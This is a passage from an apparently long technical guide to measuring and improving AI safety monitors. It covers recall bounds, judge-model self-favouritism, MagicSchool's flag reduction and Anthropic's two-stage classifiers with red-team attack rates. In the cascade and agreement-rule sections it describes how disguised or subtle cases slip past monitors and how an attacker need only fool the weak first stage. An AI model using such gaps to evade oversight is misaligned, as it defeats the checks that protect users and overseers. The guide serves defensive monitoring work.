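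Rare harms cause the opposite problem. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs reviewed prisoners' medical records and agreed in 92.9% of cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12 because harm was so rare that they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. A random sample of flags would give a similar result, so the operator should add more cases that look serious to the sample and report how often a second grader confirms a serious grade. In the invented example, the second grader confirms 6 out of 10 serious grades.

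### Whether there are enough serious cases

A monitor that catches every serious test case may still miss many real ones. Let *m* be the share of serious cases it misses. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that such a result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

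*m* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

With no misses in 100 cases, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as 3%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) gives slightly stricter limits for monitors at an education company. Catching 12 of 12 severe cases supports a lower bound of 73.5% recall at 95% confidence, and catching 79 of 79 supports 95.4%. These limits are stricter because they come from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and so replaces the 3 in 3/*n* with about 3.7. The 3/*n* shortcut is also rough when *n* is as small as 12.

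To show recall of at least 99% by the one-sided rule, a monitor would have to catch all of about 300 cases. A single miss raises the limit on the miss rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the operator would need about 470 cases. The cases also have to differ in substance, because fifty rewordings of the same request are closer to one case than to fifty.

Few operators will find that many serious cases in real traffic. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the loose threshold catches 18 of 20 serious cases, and the exact 95% interval for its recall runs from 68% to 99%. The strict threshold catches 14, and its interval of 46% to 88% overlaps widely with the first.

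Comparing two monitors on the same cases gives a clearer answer, because only the cases where they differ matter. Suppose a retrained monitor misses eight serious cases that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, the chance that all eight differences favored the same monitor would be 1 in 128. With four differences, the chance would be 1 in 8, too high to rule out luck.

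### Whether the ranking survives other weights

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares language models as monitors on about 1,400 items from seven safety tests. To show how the best choice depends on the operator's priorities, Hu uses the formula

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. The table applies it to five of the models, assuming that 5% of items are harmful.

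| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Cost per 100 items, λ = 1 | Cost per 100 items, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 80.9 | 84.4 |

OLMo ranks first when a miss and a false positive count equally, although it misses more than half of the harmful items. When a miss counts ten times as much, OLMo falls to fourth and Qwen2.5-32B leads. Qwen2.5-32B overtakes OLMo when a miss counts about 3.7 times as much as a false positive. If only one item in 1,000 were harmful, a miss would have to count about 194 times as much, so a test with the wrong base rate can mislead as badly as one with the wrong weights.

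Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Gemma makes fewer errors of both kinds than Llama, so it ranks higher however heavily misses are weighted. A better candidate can also make it unnecessary to agree on weights. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu tested for reference but did not rank, would have weighted error scores of 6.7 and 17.9, lower than all five models in both columns.

The operator should also check how the score changes when the line between minor and serious moves. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) graded 4,000 items on five levels of severity and varied which levels counted as violations. They reset the threshold of a monitor called Qwen3Guard for each definition of a violation, but its F1 on users' prompts was still 19.2% lower when only the two highest levels counted than when every level above harmless did.

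A ranking can hold even when graders disagree about absolute severity. The four evaluators in Kim, Tanase and Mallon's *DisaBench* (2026) rated how harmful prompts were to disabled people. Their typical ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. An operator can check whether a ranking of monitors holds by recalculating the scores with each grader's grades. If the leading monitor changes between graders, or between weights that the safety team considers reasonable, a tie is the fairest result to report.

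### Whether the labels are independent of the monitor

A language model that grades severity may share the monitor's mistakes, which is one reason for caution about Anthropic's 94% recall for high-priority conversations.

Research on AI judges gives good reason to worry about this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names gives little protection. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect either.

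The bias extends to related models. *CAREBench* (2026) tested answers for risks to children and found that judges were less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family. The effect was modest and remained after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved similarly to them.

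These findings apply most directly to monitors for model misbehaviour, since a judge from the same model family may rate that misbehaviour too leniently. In misuse cases, the grader judges a user's request, so shared blind spots are the bigger danger.

A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that repeated runs of GPT-4o as a judge agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98. But in the most common type of disagreement with clinicians, the judge rated answers as having a high potential for harm when clinicians considered them best practice. An operator using those grades would count good answers as serious violations.

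Agreement between different models can be misleading too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models to rate hateful comments on ten questions, most with five possible answers. Each step up the scale, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", should require a more hateful comment. The steps were out of order for the questions about the most severe content (dehumanisation, violence and genocide), even though the models agreed well with one another about violence.

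An operator can test for circular labels by scoring the monitor against two sets of grades, one from a related model and one from people who haven't seen any model's output. If recall is 94% on the first set and 70% on the second, the 94% figure is not reliable. An unrelated model is a weaker substitute for people, since *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found only moderate agreement among the automated safety judges it compared, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.66.

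People's grades can also depend on a model if the graders start from its suggestions. Ding and colleagues had a language model draft each label before people checked it, which raised their speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. The final labels matched the drafts for 70% of prompts and 63% of responses, so the checkers didn't accept every draft. But the researchers could learn how much the drafts influenced the checkers only by having people grade a sample without seeing them.

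A test can also favour a monitor that trained on overlapping data. Two of the monitors Hu tested had this overlap with one of the seven tests, so Hu reports those results separately.

### Whether the score predicts harm

Grades are useful if the cases people call serious lead to more harm. An operator can check the grades against enforcement decisions, repeat offences, later incidents or harm that outsiders discover, but each of these is a biased measure of harm.

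Enforcement is the easiest outcome to count and probably the least informative. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Violent hate was no more likely to be gone than other hate, though the sample could have revealed only a large difference. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets. Even a sound severity scale for hate speech would have failed a test against those removals. Bans also tend to follow flags, so a monitor may seem to predict bans that its own flags caused.

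*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African clinics, offers a better model. Reviewers recorded whether the advice was unsafe and then whether follow-up data showed that the patient had been harmed. This kind of follow-up is harder for an AI company because it may never learn what a user did next, while clinics often see the patient again.

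Acting on a flag makes the score harder to check, because it changes the outcome. Suppose a monitor flags 100 users as serious, and 30 of them would go on to do harm. The operator bans all 100, which stops the 30. It takes no action against another 1,000 users with minor flags, and 10 of them do harm. The records then show harm after none of the serious flags and 1% of the minor ones, so the severity grades look backwards even though they are right. If the 30 instead moved to another company's model and did harm there, the operator's records would look the same, and it would wrongly conclude that the ban had prevented the harm.

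The operator can recover some of the missing evidence by logging low-risk flags without acting on them. Suppose it follows 2,000 randomly chosen users with minor flags for three months, and none commits a serious violation. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, at most about 0.15% of such users would do so in that time. This comes close to measuring overdiagnosis directly, but it covers only harm the operator can observe, and users may continue elsewhere.

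Leaving some flagged cases alone as a control group is acceptable only when the likely harm is small and the operator will step in as soon as a case gets worse. It would be wrong to let a suspected child abuser or bomb-maker continue for the sake of a comparison, since the potential victims never agreed to take part. Operators therefore can't test the effect of the most serious flags this way.

Staggered roll-outs raise fewer objections. The operator can introduce a new threshold for randomly chosen accounts first and for everyone else a month later, then compare the two groups. Some users wait longer for better protection, or face extra blocks earlier, but that is fair if nobody yet knows which threshold is better. Offenders with several accounts can make the comparison less reliable. Serious incidents are also too rare to compare this way. If an operator learns of two a year, it could take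 decades to show that a new threshold had halved them, so the operator would have to compare something more common, such as repeat violations.

An operator can use old cases to test the score without experimenting on anyone. If a court has convicted someone who used the model to plan a fraud, the operator can mix the saved conversations with ordinary ones, run them all through the monitor, and have graders assess them without knowing which are which. A good score should rank the fraud near the top. But solved crimes are probably cruder than unsolved ones. The test also requires keeping conversations for years, including private details about victims, and this is hard to justify for users who have done nothing wrong. Keeping only the cases that investigators have already requested would limit the intrusion.

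### Whether a team can game the score

Once a score affects budgets or promotions, the people who run the monitor have a reason to improve it however they can. The simplest way is to grade more cases as serious. In the earlier net benefit calculation, the strict threshold scored 894 units higher than the loose one. Regrading one of the loose threshold's 1,000 extra minor catches as serious would add 999 units and reverse the result. This can happen without cheating, because a grader who wants the new version to succeed may resolve every doubtful case in its favour.

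To prevent this, the operator can have people outside the team grade the cases without knowing which version flagged each one. It can also mix the same 100 old cases into every round. If graders called 10 of them serious in January and 17 in June, their standard has loosened, and some of the monitor's apparent improvement may be due to that. The operator should set the weights before anyone sees the results, because a team that can choose them afterwards will usually find weights that favour its preferred version.

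Planted test cases can become too easy even if they stay out of the training data, because developers may keep adjusting the monitor until it catches them all. Even choosing the best of many versions inflates the result. If 20 versions each have a true recall of 80%, and their errors are independent, the best will catch about 45 of 50 planted cases by luck, for an apparent recall of 90%.

A second set of cases that the team has never seen gives a fairer estimate of how well the chosen version of the monitor works. If the monitor catches all 50 familiar cases but only 38 of 50 new ones of similar difficulty, the team has tuned it to the familiar cases. After this test, the new set is no longer secret either, so someone outside the team has to keep writing more cases.

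## Cutting low-value flags without losing serious cases

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, cut its monitors' flags on a fixed set of test answers from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. This work, described by Rohlfs and colleagues, is the closest published evidence that an operator can remove nearly all its low-value flags and still catch severe failures. But the severe failures in the test were invented and deliberately obvious.

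### How MagicSchool reduced its flags

MagicSchool uses 21 language-model checks to review its products' answers to teachers and students. Each check looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress, praising poor work or stopping mid-sentence. The checks run after the conversation, and their flags help analysts decide what to fix. A separate system alerts teachers in real time when a student types something worrying.

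False positives had come to make up most of the analysts' queue. Over six months, the checks ran 2.5 million evaluations and recorded 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm. The flags were also unstable. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy check, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers were no worse.

The team ran 16 of the checks three to five times on each answer, with the same model and instructions, and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It also chose a model separately for each check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often best at judging tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 was often best at checking structure and mathematics.

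Most of the rubrics, the written definitions of each failure, became narrower. The old sycophancy rubric counted three phrases of praise close together as a failure, so the check flagged warm feedback that also corrected the student's mistakes. The new one requires at least five such phrases, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

To make sure the checks still caught severe failures, the team prepared 570 unmistakable examples of them. Any new version of a critical check, such as the one for student safety, had to flag all of its severe examples before the team considered how few flags it raised elsewhere. The team rejected one version because it passed a response that answered a student's homework question but ignored the student's remark that everything was falling apart.

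| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on 2,482 test answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe examples caught by the weakest check | 73.3% | 100% |

### How much the result proves

Most of the 43 confirmed failures were minor. Thirty were answers that were cut off or badly formatted, which belong to MagicSchool's lowest severity category, and about five more were mathematical errors. The four critical checks together raised only 10 flags, down from about 100. The evidence on serious cases therefore comes from the 570 severe examples, and the rise in confirmed failures from 24 to 43 adds little to it.

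Requiring several runs to agree can only remove flags, so the additional correct flags must have come from another change. In an early experiment on three critical checks, requiring three runs to agree reduced flags by about 40%. The team had also added tougher wording to the rubrics for nine checks and changed the model for the mathematics check, which improved most on severe examples. Based on the team's records, the new rubrics appear to have caused most of the improvement, but the team never tested each change separately.

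The perfect score on severe examples is also weaker evidence than it seems. The team left out borderline cases and, for most checks, kept an example only if several language models also recognised the failure, so failures that models tend to overlook were unlikely to enter the test. Some of the models that wrote the examples also serve as judges. The examples about student safety and discrimination avoid both problems because people assembled them with help from an unrelated model. Some checks had as few as 12 severe examples, too few to rule out a substantial miss rate.

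The team tuned the checks on the same 2,482 answers that it used to count flags, so the reduction may be smaller on new answers. It also audited the old flags partly with fixed rules but read all 88 new ones by hand. If the rules wrongly dismissed some real failures, the old checks were more accurate than they appear.

MagicSchool's results apply least to live misuse. A product flaw will probably recur, so the checks get another chance to catch it, but an attacker may need only one answer. Rohlfs and colleagues say that requiring every run to agree would not suit front-line moderation.

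### Why agreement can lose subtle cases

Suppose a single run flags 99% of blatant serious cases, 60% of subtle serious cases and 20% of harmless cases that look suspicious. If the runs are independent, the rule for combining them affects the three groups very differently.

| Rule for raising a flag | Blatant serious cases | Subtle serious cases | Suspicious but harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
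| One run | 99% | 60% | 20% |
| Two runs out of three | Nearly 100% | 65% | 10% |
| All three runs | 97% | 22% | 0.8% |
| All five runs | 95% | 8% | 0.03% |

Requiring three runs to agree removes 96% of the false positives here, but also nearly two thirds of the correct flags on subtle serious cases. A test that contained only blatant cases would hardly show this loss. In practice, runs of the same model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the operator would lose fewer subtle cases and remove fewer false positives than in this example.

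In one of MagicSchool's test examples, a student mentioned having written a note the night before, along with other signs of distress, during a conversation about schoolwork. The AI's answer ignored the crisis, yet some candidate versions of the student safety check passed it. The team rejected those versions because a person had recognised the failure.

MagicSchool logs cases in which the runs disagree, but the log can't contain every subtle case because, to save money, a check stops as soon as one run finds no failure. With three runs, the subtle cases in the table would produce a flag 22% of the time and a log entry 38% of the time. The other 40% would produce neither because the first run would find no failure. An operator could complete all the runs on a random sample of cases to see what stopping early misses.

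It is safer to require agreement across all three runs only for minor categories, such as rude language. A single run could still flag a possible weapons request or a student in danger.

### A cheap filter followed by a stronger one

An operator can screen all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and send only suspicious cases to a better one, instead of running one model several times. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Anthropic on prompts about biological weapons. One of the first-stage classifiers was a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe adds very little compute because the model has already produced those activations.

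If *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on, then

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage.

Suppose a probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the main model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier that costs as much as the main model. Together, the probe and classifier cost 5.1% as much as the main model. In the experiment, the best first stages cut costs more than tenfold without significantly worsening detection.

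Sometimes the two stages together did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the classifiers made different mistakes, so the weak one screened out many more false positives than true positives. But they didn't test attackers trying to fool the system. Prompts that the weak classifier labels harmless never reach the strong one, so an attacker only has to get past the weak one.

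Anthropic tested a later version against such attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The probe gets 55% of the weight in the final score, so the second classifier's score doesn't simply replace the probe's. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that got detailed answers to most of the eight dangerous test questions. They had found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on an older system, nearly four times the rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

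The new system flagged 0.05% of queries in live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. Anthropic's comparison of its recent systems suggests that the second stage was not responsible for this drop.

| System | Share of live queries refused | Successful attacks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 8.9 |
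| The same approach in two stages | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final version, with a probe | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Having the monitor read prompts and answers together nearly halved refusals and more than halved successful attacks. Splitting the work into two stages mainly saved money. An operator with too many flags might therefore gain more from giving its monitor the whole conversation than from adding a filter.

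A second stage can also lose serious cases that the first one caught. If both stages must flag a case and their errors are independent, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates, according to *Agentic Security* (2026). Suppose the operator in the earlier example sends all 6,408 flags from the loose threshold to a second stage, which confirms 90% of the serious violations, 30% of the minor ones and 5% of the harmless conversations. Reviewers would get about 690 flags, including 16 serious cases, compared with 514 flags and 14 serious cases from the strict threshold.

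This is a good result, but the two serious cases that the second stage drops could be the most skilfully disguised ones. A second model from the same family as the first would also tend to repeat the first one's mistakes and leave many false positives in the queue. *Agentic Security* recommends using a different provider, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule that the first model can't get around.

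The second stage also has to be accurate enough to overrule the first. *SilentCall* (2026) tested two-stage monitors on 10,007 commands issued by AI agents. The smallest second-stage model wrongly flagged only 0.73% of legitimate commands, but it missed two malicious ones that the first stage had caught. All the malicious commands were the same attack placed in different conversations, so a more varied test might have found more misses.

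A monitor that uses more compute can catch fewer harmful passages. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, while a large language model reading the text caught 72.7% at a similar limit on false positives. If the language model had to confirm every alarm from the probe at the same threshold, the combined system could catch at most 72.7%.

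### Priority ranking and separate queues

Ranking flags changes the order in which reviewers read them without deleting any. It works best when based on likely severity as well as the monitor's confidence, like the priority that Anthropic's self-assessment gives each conversation.

When flags are ranked, reviewers may never reach the bottom of the list. Makhijani and colleagues simulated this at Facebook with three groups of queues, A, B and C. Most of the valuable reviews were in A and C. In one version, reviewers took cases from A first, then B, then C. In the other, 40% of assignments came from B and 60% from A and C together. The strict order did better when reviewers were scarce, because they spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, the fixed shares did better, because reviewers got to C sooner. A strict order that put C ahead of B might have beaten both, so an operator whose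 strict order performs poorly should first check whether the queues are in the right order.

An operator can also give serious categories their own queue and reviewers, so that a large number of rude-language flags can't delay a possible weapons case. But the weapons reviewers may sometimes have nothing to do, and a serious case placed in the wrong category will wait in the slow queue. Reviewers of that queue need a quick way to transfer such cases.

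With either method, the operator should reserve some reviews for random low-priority flags. If a million conversations arrive every day and reviewers can read 1,000 flags, they might read the top 900 and a random 100 of the other flags raised at the loose threshold. The random reviews would find only about two more serious cases a month, but those cases would show which kinds the ranking puts too low.

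### Grouping flags by account

Grouping flags by account lets a reviewer examine one person's 200 minor flags as a single case, and can reveal split tasks like the phishing campaign described earlier. It also lets the operator watch some accounts more closely. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gives its monitor more context for higher-risk accounts, in addition to the stricter refusals mentioned earlier. Other accounts keep the ordinary limits, so this adds fewer flags and refusals than a stricter rule for all users would.

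Reviewing only accounts with several flags would miss an attacker who needs just one answer. OpenAI is less worried about this in biology, because it expects someone making a weapon to need repeated help tailored to their problems. But a single exchange might sometimes be enough, as thezvi has argued, so one flag in a serious category should lead to a review, even if minor flags have to accumulate before they do.

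Grouping can also compound mistakes against a harmless user, because a few mistaken flags may bring stricter treatment of the account in later conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that its safeguards can interrupt even tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity. Suspicion should fade if no new evidence appears, and reviewers should be able to clear an account.

### Logging minor cases without review

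The operator can log minor flags without sending them to anyone. This takes no reviewer time, and the operator can use the log to group flags by account. The log also makes later investigations much easier. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to look for misuse because it had no record of flags from its contractor platforms.

Serious cases in the log go unread unless something prompts a search, and random sampling would miss many of them. The operator should therefore periodically run the whole log through a stronger model, particularly after discovering a new kind of attack. The log also contains private conversations, so the operator should delete old entries and restrict who can search it.

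### How to change a monitor

Before seeing how many flags a new version removes, the operator should decide what share of serious cases the monitor must catch. Otherwise, the operator may rationalize accepting a lower share. The serious test cases should include disguised ones, because almost any version would pass a test with only blatant cases. The operator should also limit how late flags may come. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, measures lateness as the average share of a conversation that passes before a correct alarm.

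Next, the operator can run the new version on past traffic, then on live traffic alongside the old version, without letting the new one block anything. Anthropic ran its two-stage system this way for a month on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If possible, the operator should test one change at a time to see what each one contributed.

People should then grade the cases where the versions disagree, without knowing which version flagged them. In the two-stage example, the new system drops about 5,700 flags per million conversations, and about two of these are serious. A small random sample would probably miss both, so graders should start with the dropped flags that another model rates as potentially most severe. They also need to read anything that only the new version flags, because those cases could offset some of the losses. A general check that the new version still triggers on harmful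 content, like Anthropic's for Fable 5, can't replace this comparison.

Before the new version takes over, the operator should write down what would justify switching back to the old one. Missing a planted case that the monitor has to catch is an obvious reason. Losses in real traffic require more judgment. If the versions disagree about four serious cases in the first month, the new one would miss at least three of them 31% of the time even if both were equally good. Switching back after such a result still makes sense if flags only go to reviewers, because the old version wastes some of their time while the new one may be letting attacks through. If flags block users, the operator should also consider how many harmless people the old version would interrupt.

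For this comparison to work, the operator has to keep the old version running in the background, at least until it has seen enough serious cases. The operator should also watch for changes it didn't make. After an upgrade like the one that disrupted MagicSchool's factual accuracy check, a sudden jump in flags is easy to notice, but a sudden fall could be mistaken for an improvement. A sudden change in either direction should trigger the same tests as a deliberate change, and the operator should keep using the previous model until the new one passes them.
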